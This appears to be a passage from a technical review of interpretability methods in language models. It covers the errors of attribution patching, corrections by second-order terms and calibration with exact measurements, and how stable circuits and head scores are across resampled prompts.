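Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time. It then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. If the indirect effect passes through a single later layer, blocking that layer gives 5, blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and the other ten estimates stay at 0.05, so the result is 5.5/11 = 0.5. This happens to equal the true value, but GradDrop is only meant to keep the head on the list. Taking absolute values also removes the sign of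 the effect, so GradDrop can't distinguish a head like 10.7, which opposes the right answer, from one that supports it.

The combined method is called AtP\*. Kramár and colleagues use the estimates to decide which components to patch exactly, starting with the highest scores. Missed components are the more serious error, because the exact measurements remove false positives but a component that scores too low may never be measured.

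### The second-order term

Zhang and Wang look for the source of the error in the next term of the expansion that attribution patching cuts short:

effect = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The Hessian matrix H describes how the gradient changes as the head's output changes, so the middle term corrects for the curvature of M at the starting point. A second backward pass gives the product Hδ directly, without computing the whole matrix. Adding the middle term makes the error shrink with the cube of the patch's size instead of the square.

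Earlier corrections to gradient estimates used the curvature close to the patched component, such as that of a neuron's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times larger than this local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). Corrections based on local curvature produced errors above 750 per cent, worse than no correction. Most of the error in the gradient estimate therefore comes from how later layers respond to the patch.

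Their reliability score compares the missing term with the original estimate:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |g · δ|

A score near 0 suggests that the estimate is accurate. At around 1, the missing term is about as large as the estimate and could cancel it or change its sign. The score is unhelpful when the estimate is close to zero, because even a tiny correction then gives a large ratio.

One correction can overshoot if the patch is large. Suppose the logit difference is 1 − e^(−x), which rises steeply at first and then levels off, and the patch moves x from 0 to 3. At x = 0, the slope is 1 and the second derivative is −1.

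| Method | Estimated effect | Size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.95 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 3.00 | 2.05 |
| One-step correction | −1.50 | 2.45 |
| Three-step correction | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Five-step correction | 0.88 | 0.07 |

The one-step correction subtracts 4.5 from an estimate of 3, which gives the wrong sign and a larger error than the uncorrected estimate. R is 1.5, which correctly indicates that the first estimate is unreliable, but not that the correction will fail. The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal parts and recalculates the gradient and curvature at the start of each. Its error bound falls with the square of K, so using five steps instead of one reduces the bound 25-fold.

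### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang compared the estimates with exact patching in models ranging in size from GPT-2 small to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, they reported the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. They measured effects on the log-probability of the right token rather than on the logit difference. In the Greater-Than task, the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should choose a later year.

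| Task | Model | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | GPT-2 small | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Mary and John | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Mary and John | Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Factual recall | Gemma-2-2B | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
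| Factual recall | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Factual recall | Gemma-2-9B | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

Five steps remove most of the error on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubles the error, as in the overshooting example. Three or more steps bring the error back down, but only to slightly below that of the uncorrected estimate.

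On factual recall, estimates for the strongest components remain poor under every correction. Zhang and Wang corrupted these prompts by inserting a random token, rather than by exchanging two names as in the Mary and John pairs. Random tokens can't fully explain the error, because the Greater-Than prompts also contained them and Llama-3.1-8B had a much smaller error there. Integrated gradients, calculated for one head at a time with ten steps, left an error of 40.6 per cent in Gemma-2-2B, almost the same as with the five-step correction. In theory that method converges on the exact effect, so either ten steps are too few for these prompts or the estimates and the exact measurements differ in some other way.

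Gradient estimates are more accurate for the typical head. Across all attention heads in Gemma-2-2B, the median error was 7.4 per cent before correction and 0.8 per cent after one correction step. On one set of 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, the error for heads was 4.4 per cent with attribution patching, 2.9 per cent with Zhang and Wang's own implementation of AtP\*, and 1.0 per cent with the one-step correction. Most heads have small effects, so a low median is weak evidence of accuracy for the few heads that a researcher is likely to name in a circuit.

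Head 4.11 of GPT-2 small shows how one bad estimate can change a circuit. Over 50 Mary and John prompts, exact patching measured its effect as 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.174, which ranked it 27th. Averaging over all 50 prompts did not remove the error, so adding more prompts of the same kind probably wouldn't either. Head 4.11 was the only head that attribution patching missed from the top 15, top 20 and top 26 heads by exact patching.

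The one-step correction raised head 4.11's score to 0.404 and its rank to 12th. A researcher who saw its reliability score of 1.32 would have known not to trust the first estimate. Zhang and Wang call 4.11 a duplicate-token head, but Wang and colleagues list it as a previous-token head. The head's influence passes through several later heads before it reaches the answer, which may be why a linear estimate misses so much of it.

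### Correcting only the doubtful heads

Zhang and Wang propose scoring every component with attribution patching, then correcting only those with a high R. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, a threshold of 0.1 achieved 97 per cent of the improvement from correcting every component, with 28 per cent of the computation.

Other tests were less favourable. In a sample of heads and MLP neurons from Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the components with errors above 50 per cent, but it flagged 40 per cent of the sample, and only about a third of the flagged components had errors that large. In another test on the same model, the threshold flagged 7 per cent of components, and correcting them lowered the median error by 10 per cent. The median is a poor measure of success here, because correcting so few components can hardly change it, even if they are the ones with large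 errors.

The compute figure also needs care because R contains the second-order term. A researcher who has computed R for a head therefore already has its one-step correction. Flagging saves work only if the score takes less compute than the correction that follows.

Zhang and Wang do describe a cheap calculation, which handles all heads together in two backward passes per prompt. In GPT-2 small, it took 1.1 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.4 for attribution patching. But when all the heads move at once, the product Hδ combines contributions from all of them. The term for head i becomes

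½ Σ_j δ_iᵀ H_ij δ_j

where j runs over every head and H_ij records how a change in head j alters the gradient for head i. Only the part with j = i belongs to head i alone. The rest comes from interactions, which patching one head doesn't measure.

When only a few heads have doubtful estimates, the simplest remedy is to patch those heads exactly. This takes one forward pass per head and prompt, while a separate one-step correction takes one forward and two backward passes and still leaves an error. Exact patching may be practical for every head in Llama-3.1-8B. If the ten-step benchmark needs 25 days, exact patching should need about 20 hours, because it takes about a thirtieth of the computation. Zhang and Wang report 2.4 to 28.7 hours for the one-step correction in models of this size. The corrections are more useful for edges, neurons and other components that are too numerous to patch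 one by one.

### Agreement on the top heads in Llama-3.1-70B

Results from a larger model look much better for attribution patching. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) compared attention heads with recordings of human brain activity during a pattern-completion task. Each prompt gives seven words in a pattern such as AAABAAA, and the model has to supply the eighth, here B. To score a head, they inserted its average output on intact prompts into prompts with a scrambled pattern and measured the gain in the probability of the right answer.

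Exact patching and attribution patching were both used to score the 5,120 heads of Llama-3.1-70B on the same prompts. The two methods shared 95 per cent of their top 20 heads, 90 per cent of their top 50 and 91 per cent of their top 150. The Pearson correlation between the scores was 0.98, but the Spearman correlation, which compares only their ranks, was 0.60.

Pearson correlation depends mostly on the few heads with large effects. Suppose 20 heads have effects between 0.05 and 0.5, the other 5,100 have effects between −0.001 and 0.001, and the estimates are off by about 0.001. These errors barely affect the top 20 but scramble the order of the other 5,100. Spearman correlation weights all ranks equally, so it falls even though the large effects agree.

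Zhang and Wang's results follow the same pattern. On the Mary and John task in Llama-3.1-8B, attribution patching and exact patching had a Kendall correlation of 0.41, so they ordered about 70 per cent of head pairs the same way. The one-step correction doesn't necessarily improve the full ranking. In GPT-2 small, it recovered every head in the true top 20 but left the Kendall correlation unchanged at 0.57.

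High agreement in Llama-3.1-70B does not rule out large errors in effect size. If every estimate were exactly half the true effect, the Pearson correlation would be 1 and the top 20 would match perfectly. Zhang and Wang's percentages would reflect those errors. Attribution patching can therefore be accurate enough to choose heads for further study but not to report how much each one contributes.

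Pinier and colleagues then used attribution patching alone on 16 other models, and note that a check on one model doesn't establish the method's accuracy on the rest. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) found that its agreement with exact patching differed sharply between two models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They corrupted the instructions, for example by exchanging "left" and "right". The Pearson correlation between the two methods was 0.95 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.09 in π0.5. For some layers of π0.5, attribution patching estimated almost no effect from a change of direction, while exact patching found a strongly negative one.

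Wulff and Cangelosi patched the outputs of whole attention layers. A linear estimate is likely to be worse for a whole layer than for a single head, so their result doesn't show that head scores would fail in π0.5. But good agreement in one model is weak evidence of good agreement in another, as their result shows, so a researcher should patch at least a sample of heads exactly in each new model.

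### Removing a set of heads

Even exact scores for single heads can't reliably predict the effect of removing many heads together. Pinier and colleagues' patching scores measure the effect of restoring one head's output at the last token of a scrambled prompt, whereas in their removal experiment they set the outputs of many heads to zero at every token of an intact prompt.

The scores were still useful for choosing which heads to remove. After Pinier and colleagues removed the 125 highest-scoring heads in Llama-3.1-70B, 2.4 per cent of the total, accuracy fell from 71.5 per cent to below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. But low-scoring heads also matter collectively, since removing 800 random heads, most of which probably had tiny scores, typically brought accuracy below 50 per cent.

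When heads are redundant, their joint effect can be much larger than the sum of their individual effects. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all eleven name movers and backup name movers from GPT-2 small together, which did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

An all-or-nothing measure can exaggerate the difference. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines models that must choose between what an image shows and what they already know. In Qwen-VL 7B, a group of 21 heads promotes the answer from prior knowledge. Removing all 21 changed some answers, and for 85.5 per cent of those, removing any one head alone did not change the answer. Removing a single head still lowered the margin of the prior answer by 0.2 to 1.7, so the heads contributed individually, but usually not enough to reverse the choice. In PaliGemma 3B,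 35.3 per cent of the changed answers required removing more than one head, and one head accounted for 60.3 per cent of the group's effect.

To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues measure each head's effect in the intact model and again after removing a chosen set of heads (here the three name movers), then rank heads by how much their effect grows. They tested whether this ranking placed GPT-2 small's eight backup name movers above other heads, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the same scale, ablating single heads in the intact model scored 0.60, and attribution patching, which estimates effects from gradients, scored 0.65. The exact measurement did no better than the gradient estimate because both were made while the name movers were still working.

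Measuring the growth in effect scored 0.94 and took two runs per head for each prompt. The method requires a researcher to decide first which heads to remove. When Gong and colleagues replaced the three name movers with other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40.

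## Correcting estimates over thousands of prompts with a few exact measurements

Attribution patching can score a head far too low, as Zhang and Wang found with head 4.11 of GPT-2 small. Adding prompts reduces random error, but not an error that has the same sign on every prompt. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) use this consistency in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. They patch some heads exactly on a few prompts, measure how far off the estimates are, and use those errors to improve estimates on thousands of other prompts.

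### Random and persistent error

Suppose the estimates for two heads are off by 0.2 on every prompt. Head A's error is equally likely to be positive or negative, while head B's estimate is always too low. The table gives the typical error in each head's average score.

| Prompts averaged | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.2 |

Adding prompts reduces head A's error in proportion to the square root of their number, but it doesn't reduce head B's. If head B's true average effect is 0.5, the study will report about 0.3 however many prompts it uses, and a narrow error bar will make the wrong figure look reliable. The JCGM, the committee responsible for the international vocabulary of measurement, calls this systematic error and notes that a correction can compensate for it once it is known.

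Zhang and colleagues checked how persistent the errors are in real models by splitting their calibration prompts (those used to learn about the errors) into two halves. Across two models and three tasks, the correlation between a head's error in one half and its error in the other ranged from 0.57 to 0.81, and was highest on prompts about facts.

### How the method works

Zhang and colleagues call their method GUIDED-AP. For each head and prompt, it uses

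gap = exact effect − estimated effect

where the exact effect comes from putting the head's output on a contrasting prompt into the clean run. The version for many prompts has five steps:

1. Run attribution patching on 50 calibration prompts.
2. On each of them, exactly patch the 32 heads with the largest estimates, for a total of 1,600 exact measurements.
3. Record the gap for each measurement.
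4. Fit a model that predicts the size of a head's gap on a new prompt from its estimate there and its earlier gaps.
5. On each new prompt, run attribution patching, then exactly patch the heads with the largest predicted gaps. The other heads keep their estimates.

The model in step 4 combines a pattern shared by all heads with an adjustment for each head. After n measurements of a head, its adjustment has a weight of n/(n + 5), which is one half after five measurements and increases with more.

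Correcting a head's average effect needs no exact measurements on the new prompts:

corrected average = average estimate on new prompts + average gap on calibration prompts

If a head's average estimate is 0.30 over 5,000 prompts and its measured gaps were 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, the corrected average is 0.50. A head that was never measured keeps its uncorrected average.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the same arithmetic to combine many machine-learning predictions with a few exact labels, and trace it to the "difference estimator" in survey statistics. The correction works well when the gap between the estimate and the exact value varies less from case to case than the exact value does. When Zhang and colleagues instead averaged only the 1,600 exact measurements, the error was 5.8 to 14.9 times as large as with the correction.

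### Why size and sign serve different purposes

Suppose head A's random errors are now larger than head B's persistent ones:

| Head | Gaps on four prompts | Average size | Average with sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A researcher who can verify only one head on each prompt should choose A, because an exact measurement removes an error of 0.5 for A and only 0.2 for B. A's average over the prompts needs no correction because its errors cancel, but B's needs 0.2 added. If the researcher chose heads to verify by their average signed gap, A would therefore come last, even though its estimates on individual prompts are worse.

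A correction improves an average only if it has the right sign and is less than twice the size of the true average gap. Head B's true average gap is 0.2, so a correction of 0.3 reduces the error to 0.1, but a correction of 0.5 increases it to 0.3.

### Calibration with curvature probes

Exact patching shows the gap only for the patched heads. Zhang and colleagues also tested ProbeCal, a variant that covers all heads at once and estimates the curvature term in Zhang and Wang's second-order correction. In the Hessian matrix G, the diagonal entry G_ii is head i's own curvature, and the other entries G_ij are its interactions with other heads.

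The method gives each head a random sign z_i, either +1 or −1, computes the product Gz with a second backward pass, and multiplies each entry by that head's sign:

z_i (Gz)_i = G_ii + Σ_{j≠i} G_ij z_i z_j

Over many random draws, the interaction terms average to zero, leaving G_ii. Half of G_ii is the estimated gap. For example, let G have rows (0.4, 0.3) and (0.3, −0.2). The signs (+1, +1) give 0.7 and 0.1, and the signs (+1, −1) give 0.1 and −0.5. These average to the diagonal entries, 0.4 and −0.2, so the estimated gaps are 0.2 and −0.1.

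With few draws, interactions between heads leave noise in the estimate. Dharangutte and Musco (2022) show in *A Tight Analysis of Hutchinson's Diagonal Estimator* that the expected squared error, summed over all entries, equals the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries divided by the number of draws. In one test, Zhang and colleagues used eight draws on each calibration prompt for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The combined size of a head's interactions was typically 5.8 times its own curvature when they included 32 heads, and 77.2 times when they included all 1,152. Even a noiseless probe would miss part of the gap, because it measures curvature only at the starting point of the patch.

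### Average effects in two models

Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of calibration on Qwen3-8B and on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with 784 heads. The tasks were factual completion, indirect object identification (the Mary and John task) and subject–verb agreement (choosing the verb form that fits the subject). They calibrated separately for each model and task, then computed average effects over 100 new prompts. The table shows how much the error of these averages changed compared with uncorrected attribution patching.

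| Task | Model | Heads measured exactly in calibration | Change with exact calibration | Change with curvature probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual completion | Qwen3-8B | 145 of 1,152 | −75% | −46% |
| Factual completion | Qwen2.5-7B | 141 of 784 | −79% | −46% |
| Indirect object | Qwen3-8B | 121 of 1,152 | +5% | −33% |
| Indirect object | Qwen2.5-7B | 163 of 784 | +52% | −8% |
| Agreement | Qwen3-8B | 265 of 1,152 | −19% | −12% |
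| Agreement | Qwen2.5-7B | 217 of 784 | −25% | +1% |

On factual completion, correcting fewer than a fifth of the heads removed at least three quarters of the total error, so most of the error was in heads with large estimates. Exact calibration did better than the probes here, probably because it measures the whole gap. Zhang and Wang had likewise found, in other models, that correcting for curvature left most of the error on factual recall in place. On agreement, the apparent gains from exact calibration were no longer distinguishable from chance after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the number of comparisons.

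The 52 per cent rise in Qwen2.5 is consistent with selection bias. Suppose a head has a large estimate and a gap of −0.6 on 5 of the 50 calibration prompts, and a small estimate and no gap on the other 45, so its true average gap is −0.06. Step 2 measures the head only where its estimate is large, so it records an average gap of −0.6. The resulting correction is ten times too large and increases the error from 0.06 to 0.54. The probes avoid this bias because they cover every head on every calibration prompt, which may be why they did better on the indirect-object task in both models.

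*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) describes the same problem in machine learning, where choosing which examples to label biases what a model learns, and corrects it by weighting the examples. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, choose each measurement with a known probability and divide the gap by that probability. In the example above, a researcher might always measure the head on the five prompts with large estimates, and on each of the others with probability 0.1. Each measurement on those other prompts would count ten times, and the expected correction would be the true −0.06. But weighting can't correct the bias in measurements already collected by always taking the 32 largest estimates, since the other heads had no chance of selection. Small probabilities also make the average noisier, because a few measurements have very large weights.

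The single-prompt version of GUIDED-AP shows the value of a representative sample. Zhang and colleagues applied it to MLP neurons, of which Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 per layer. They made 256 exact measurements per layer. The first 64 covered neurons with both small and large estimates, and the median gap between their exact and estimated values was added to every unmeasured neuron's estimate. The other 192 verified the largest estimates. This lowered the error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using the same computing time only for verification. When they instead took the median gap from the neurons with the largest estimates, the error rose in eight of nine combinations of model and task.

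### Dividing a budget between estimates and exact scores

A simpler way to use a limited number of exact measurements is to verify the largest estimates in order, as Kramár and colleagues do. Zhang and colleagues compared this with choosing heads by predicted gap, giving both methods the same total computing time, including calibration, for a projected study of 10,000 prompts. The table shows how much choosing by predicted gap changed the average error on individual prompts. The column headings give the number of heads that method verified per prompt.

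| Task | Model | Exact calibration, 16 heads | Exact calibration, 128 heads | Probes, 16 heads | Probes, 128 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual completion | Qwen3-8B | +20% | −2% | +17% | −31% |
| Factual completion | Qwen2.5-7B | +18% | +2% | +5% | −35% |
| Indirect object | Qwen3-8B | −12% | −7% | −17% | −19% |
| Indirect object | Qwen2.5-7B | +29% | −12% | +39% | −15% |
| Agreement | Qwen3-8B | −3% | −4% | −2% | −12% |
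| Agreement | Qwen2.5-7B | −2% | −3% | −1% | −19% |

Learned verification with 16 heads had some of its worst results on factual completion, where correcting averages worked best. In that task, the heads with the largest estimates also had the largest errors, so simply ranking heads by their estimates found them without calibration. With 128 heads to verify, the probes did better than exact calibration in every row, probably because they also provide information about heads that exact calibration never measured.

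Both ways of choosing which heads to verify can miss an important one. Kramár and colleagues suggest using part of the budget to patch random subsets of the remaining components. Comparing the results for subsets with and without a given component gives an upper bound on the effect the estimates could have missed. The bound assumes that effects roughly add up.

A researcher who uses results as they come in to decide what to measure next, or when to stop, also needs confidence intervals that account for these decisions. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides such intervals and tests them on circuits for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small.

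### A study of 200 prompts

Calibration takes a fixed amount of time for each model and task, which Zhang and colleagues put at 384 to 1,050 seconds, including loading the model. The exact measurements were a small part of this, since 1,600 of them took 14 seconds in Qwen3-8B on factual prompts. At that rate, 600 seconds would allow about 340 extra exact measurements per prompt in a study of 200 prompts, but only about 7 per prompt in a study of 10,000. The break-even point is the number of prompts above which calibration leaves less error than spending the same time on extra exact measurements.

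Where correcting averages helped at all, it made up for its extra running time after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. Learned verification of 16 heads per prompt took 1,900 to 24,000 prompts in the cases where it made up for its extra running time. These figures are projected from running times measured on one kind of hardware, and could differ considerably on another setup. At 1,000 prompts, simply verifying more heads was the better choice in 108 of 120 comparisons, and learned verification was the better choice in none.

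A study of 200 prompts is well below all of these points. At the measured rate, exactly patching all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B on 200 short prompts would take about 34 minutes, so the best choice may be to skip the estimates. For a model too large for that, the results favour verifying as many of the largest estimates as the budget allows. Twenty tasks with 200 prompts each don't count as one study of 4,000 prompts, because each task needs its own calibration.

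### Isolated effects and the ten strongest heads

Even a perfect correction gives only the effect of changing one head while the rest of the model starts from the clean prompt. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, point out that such scores generally can't show whether a head's effect stays the same when another head changes. They tested this in GPT-2 small with pairs of heads from the Mary and John circuit, changing an S-inhibition head, a name mover, both or neither. If the two effects simply add up, then

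LD(both changed) − LD(S-inhibition changed) = LD(name mover changed) − LD(neither changed)

In the median case, the two sides differed by 2.62 per cent of the name mover's typical effect, although the largest difference within a case was typically 17.4 per cent. This is encouraging for the use of isolated scores. However, S-inhibition heads influence name movers mainly by changing where the name movers attend, and Kadu and colleagues' test leaves this out because it sets the name mover's output directly.

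All three tasks in the Qwen experiments are also tightly controlled, with one correct answer and one chosen wrong answer. On open-ended text, the errors in a head's estimates may vary more from prompt to prompt, which would make a few calibration prompts less useful for correcting the rest.

Lower average error did not reliably help to identify the strongest heads. Zhang and colleagues found that neither kind of calibration clearly improved recovery of the ten heads with the largest average effects. In one test of learned verification on Qwen3-8B, the probes lowered the error on indirect-object prompts by 11 per cent, but the share of the top ten recovered fell from 99.2 to 97.0 per cent. Average error counts all 1,152 heads equally, so it can fall because estimates improve for heads far outside the top ten.

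## How much scores vary when the prompts are resampled

Even exact patching gives a head's average effect only on the prompts used, and other prompts would give a different average. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, therefore treat a component's effect as a random quantity with a new value for each prompt pair, and a published circuit as an estimate from a sample of those values. They found that many circuits change a great deal when the sample changes.

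### Resampled circuits

Méloux and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-following version. Their three tasks were the Mary and John task, Greater-Than (completing a span of years with a later year) and subject–verb agreement.

They first patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time, on the first two tasks. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean. If the mean is 0.4 and the effects follow a bell curve, about two thirds lie between 0.2 and 0.6. Each exact score is correct for its own prompt, so this spread isn't measurement error. With gradient estimates (edge attribution patching), the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The ratio of standard deviation to mean grows without limit as the mean approaches zero, so a high ratio is less concerning for an edge with little effect than for one that belongs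 in a circuit.

To see how this variation affects whole circuits, they used the bootstrap, which imitates collecting new data by resampling the existing data. Suppose a head's effects on five prompts are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.3. A researcher draws five of these values at random, putting each back before drawing the next. One resample might be 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.38, and another 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.22. The spread of these means over many resamples estimates how much the mean would vary between samples of prompts. If the per-prompt effects are stored, the calculation needs no further runs of the model.

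Méloux and colleagues drew 100 such datasets for each model and task and repeated the whole circuit search on each dataset, using EAP-IG. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The mean overlap was 0.56 under the bootstrap, 0.79 with newly generated datasets and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts, though the last mean excludes subject–verb agreement, for which they wrote no paraphrases. On the five combinations of model and task common to all three experiments, the means were 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80 respectively.

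They suggest that individual edges vary with the sample while the general mechanism survives changes of wording. But new datasets contain sampling noise too, and two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size, so something else probably differed between the experiments. On the Mary and John task in Llama-3.2-1B, for example, the bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model on 66 per cent of prompts, while the circuits from new datasets disagreed on only 15 per cent.

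Changing the search settings could produce circuits with almost no overlap. For each task, Méloux and colleagues searched the instruction-following model under seven configurations and compared the resulting circuits with the most central one. The lowest overlap was 0.086 on Greater-Than and 0.071 on the Mary and John task. They recommend reporting overlap across at least 100 bootstrap resamples, and tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap is above 0.8.

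In earlier work, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether six published circuits preserve the model's behaviour, contain all of the relevant computation and have no superfluous parts. Circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand met these criteria, while those found in trained models met them to varying degrees. These tests start from a given circuit, so they can't show whether another sample of prompts would have led to a different one.

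### Overlap between small circuits

When circuits are small, swapping a single edge changes their Jaccard index a lot. If two circuits have k edges each and differ by s swaps, the index is (k − s)/(k + s).

| Edges in each circuit | Overlap after one swap | Swaps possible at an overlap of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5/7 = 0.71 | 0 |
| 20 | 19/21 = 0.90 | 2 |
| 100 | 99/101 = 0.98 | 11 |

Many of the circuits in the study were this small. On the Mary and John task, the instruction-following model's circuits had between 3 and 12 edges. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, seven of the eight configurations gave a circuit with a single edge. That combination of task and model had an overlap of 1.00 under the bootstrap, and excluding it lowers the mean overlap from 0.56 to 0.50. A fixed threshold of 0.8 is therefore too strict for some circuits and too lenient for others.

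Differences in circuit size also lower the index. The overlap of 0.071 comes from circuits of nine and six edges that share one edge, and the overlap of 0.086 from circuits of 10 and 28 edges that share three. In Llama-3.2-1B, one configuration produced a circuit of 448 edges on the Mary and John task. It contained all seven edges of the reference circuit, but the overlap between the two was 0.016.

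For this reason, *Circuit Condensation* (2026) also reports containment, the share of the smaller circuit that is also in the larger one. Across random seeds on the Mary and John task, the median Jaccard index was 0.53 and the median containment was 0.93. The Jaccard index was 205 times what random sets of the same sizes would give.

Some of the unstable circuits reproduced the full model's behaviour poorly. In the instruction-following model, most of the seven circuits for the Mary and John task gave a different answer from the full model on 69 per cent of prompts. Their instability is therefore weak evidence that circuits which do reproduce the model's behaviour are also unstable.

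There is also evidence of a stable core of edges. Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, varying several settings at once. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and seven appeared in more than 80 per cent of them. One of the seven connects head 9.9 to the output. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the edges selected in most of the repeated runs, which would preserve such a core.

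Settings may matter more than the prompt sample. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tried 15,840 combinations of settings on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of its edges. Mahale then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers perform the task and how many components take part. The statements differed in 73.2 per cent of pairs. Holding the prompt sample fixed lowered this only to 73.1 per cent, while holding the evaluation metric fixed lowered it to 59.4 per cent. Differences in size also affect the 4 per cent figure, because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a 10-edge circuit wholly inside a 10,000-edge one has an overlap of 0.1 per cent.

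### Stability of head scores

All of these results concern edges, and heads can be stable when edges are not. Suppose one circuit has the edges A→B, B→C and C→output, and another has A→C, B→output and C→output. They share one edge out of five, an overlap of 0.2, but both use the same three heads. Gradient estimates may also be less of a problem for heads, since Pinier and colleagues found almost the same top heads with gradient estimates as with exact patching in Llama-3.1-70B.

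The most direct test on heads gave a very stable ranking. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) prompted GPT-2 small with four words followed by the first three again, so the correct next word was the fourth. Huang zeroed each of the model's 144 heads in turn and measured how much the log-probability of the correct word fell, on two sets of 100 prompts. The rank correlation between the heads' scores on the two sets was 0.974. The simple format shared by all the prompts probably contributed to this stability.

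A ranking can also be repeatable and still wrong, because resampling prompts can't reveal a mistake in the code that computes the scores. The code that Huang started from zeroed part of the attention layer's output after the output matrix had mixed the heads. Its scores had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists had no heads in common.

On ordinary text, scores for a much smaller intervention were less repeatable. Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, removed one direction from each head's output and measured the change in the model's prediction error on two sets of 64 Wikipedia passages. The rank correlation between the sets was 0.80 in GPT-2 small, 0.53 in Pythia-410M and 0.42 in Pythia-160M. The Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing predicts how such a correlation r would rise with k times as much data:

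new correlation = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For Pythia-160M, doubling the data would raise the correlation from 0.42 to about 0.59, and reaching 0.9 would take about 800 passages per set. The formula is only approximate for rank correlations. Noise in the scores also weakens their correlation with anything else, so a weak relationship between these effects and another property of the heads might only reflect that noise.

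Scores based on where heads attend can be very stable. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text, by their attention to the relevant part of an image. Rankings from two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads. The median overlap was 84 when the images changed, 55 when the type of question changed, and 49 when attention was read from different tokens. As in Mahale's study, the choice of method mattered more than the sample. *Intrinsic Attention as Navigator* (2026) found that the top eight heads in one layer settled after 100 prompts on one dataset and 250 on another. Neither result shows that patching scores would settle as quickly.

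Scores also vary with the choice of corrupted prompts. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, patched 42 components of Qwen3.6-27B on a task that requires tracking objects as they change places. Each prompt received activations from another prompt, the donor, and Mazaheri ran the experiment with four random assignments of donors. After correction for multiple tests, 21, 19, 15 and 23 components had significant effects, but only 14 were significant in all four runs. Whole layers gave stable results, and ten of the twelve components whose significance depended on the assignment were individual heads with very small effects.

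Comparisons of head lists need a rule for ties and a baseline for chance. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found high overlap between the top ten heads of two models when they broke ties in score by a fixed rule. The overlap fell sharply when they broke ties at random. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) calculates the exact probability that two random sets of heads would overlap as much as the observed ones. Two random sets of 20 heads from 1,024 share about 0.4 heads on average (20 × 20/1,024), so even three shared heads would be unlikely by chance.

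### How many prompts are enough

If s is the standard deviation of a head's effects and n the number of independent prompts, the 95 per cent margin of error for the head's average is 1.96 × s/√n. For a margin of a given fraction of the mean, this gives

n = (1.96 × ratio / margin)²

where the ratio is the standard deviation divided by the mean. A margin of 10 per cent takes about 96 prompts at a ratio of 0.5, 384 at a ratio of 1 and 1,537 at a ratio of 2. A margin of 5 per cent takes four times as many.

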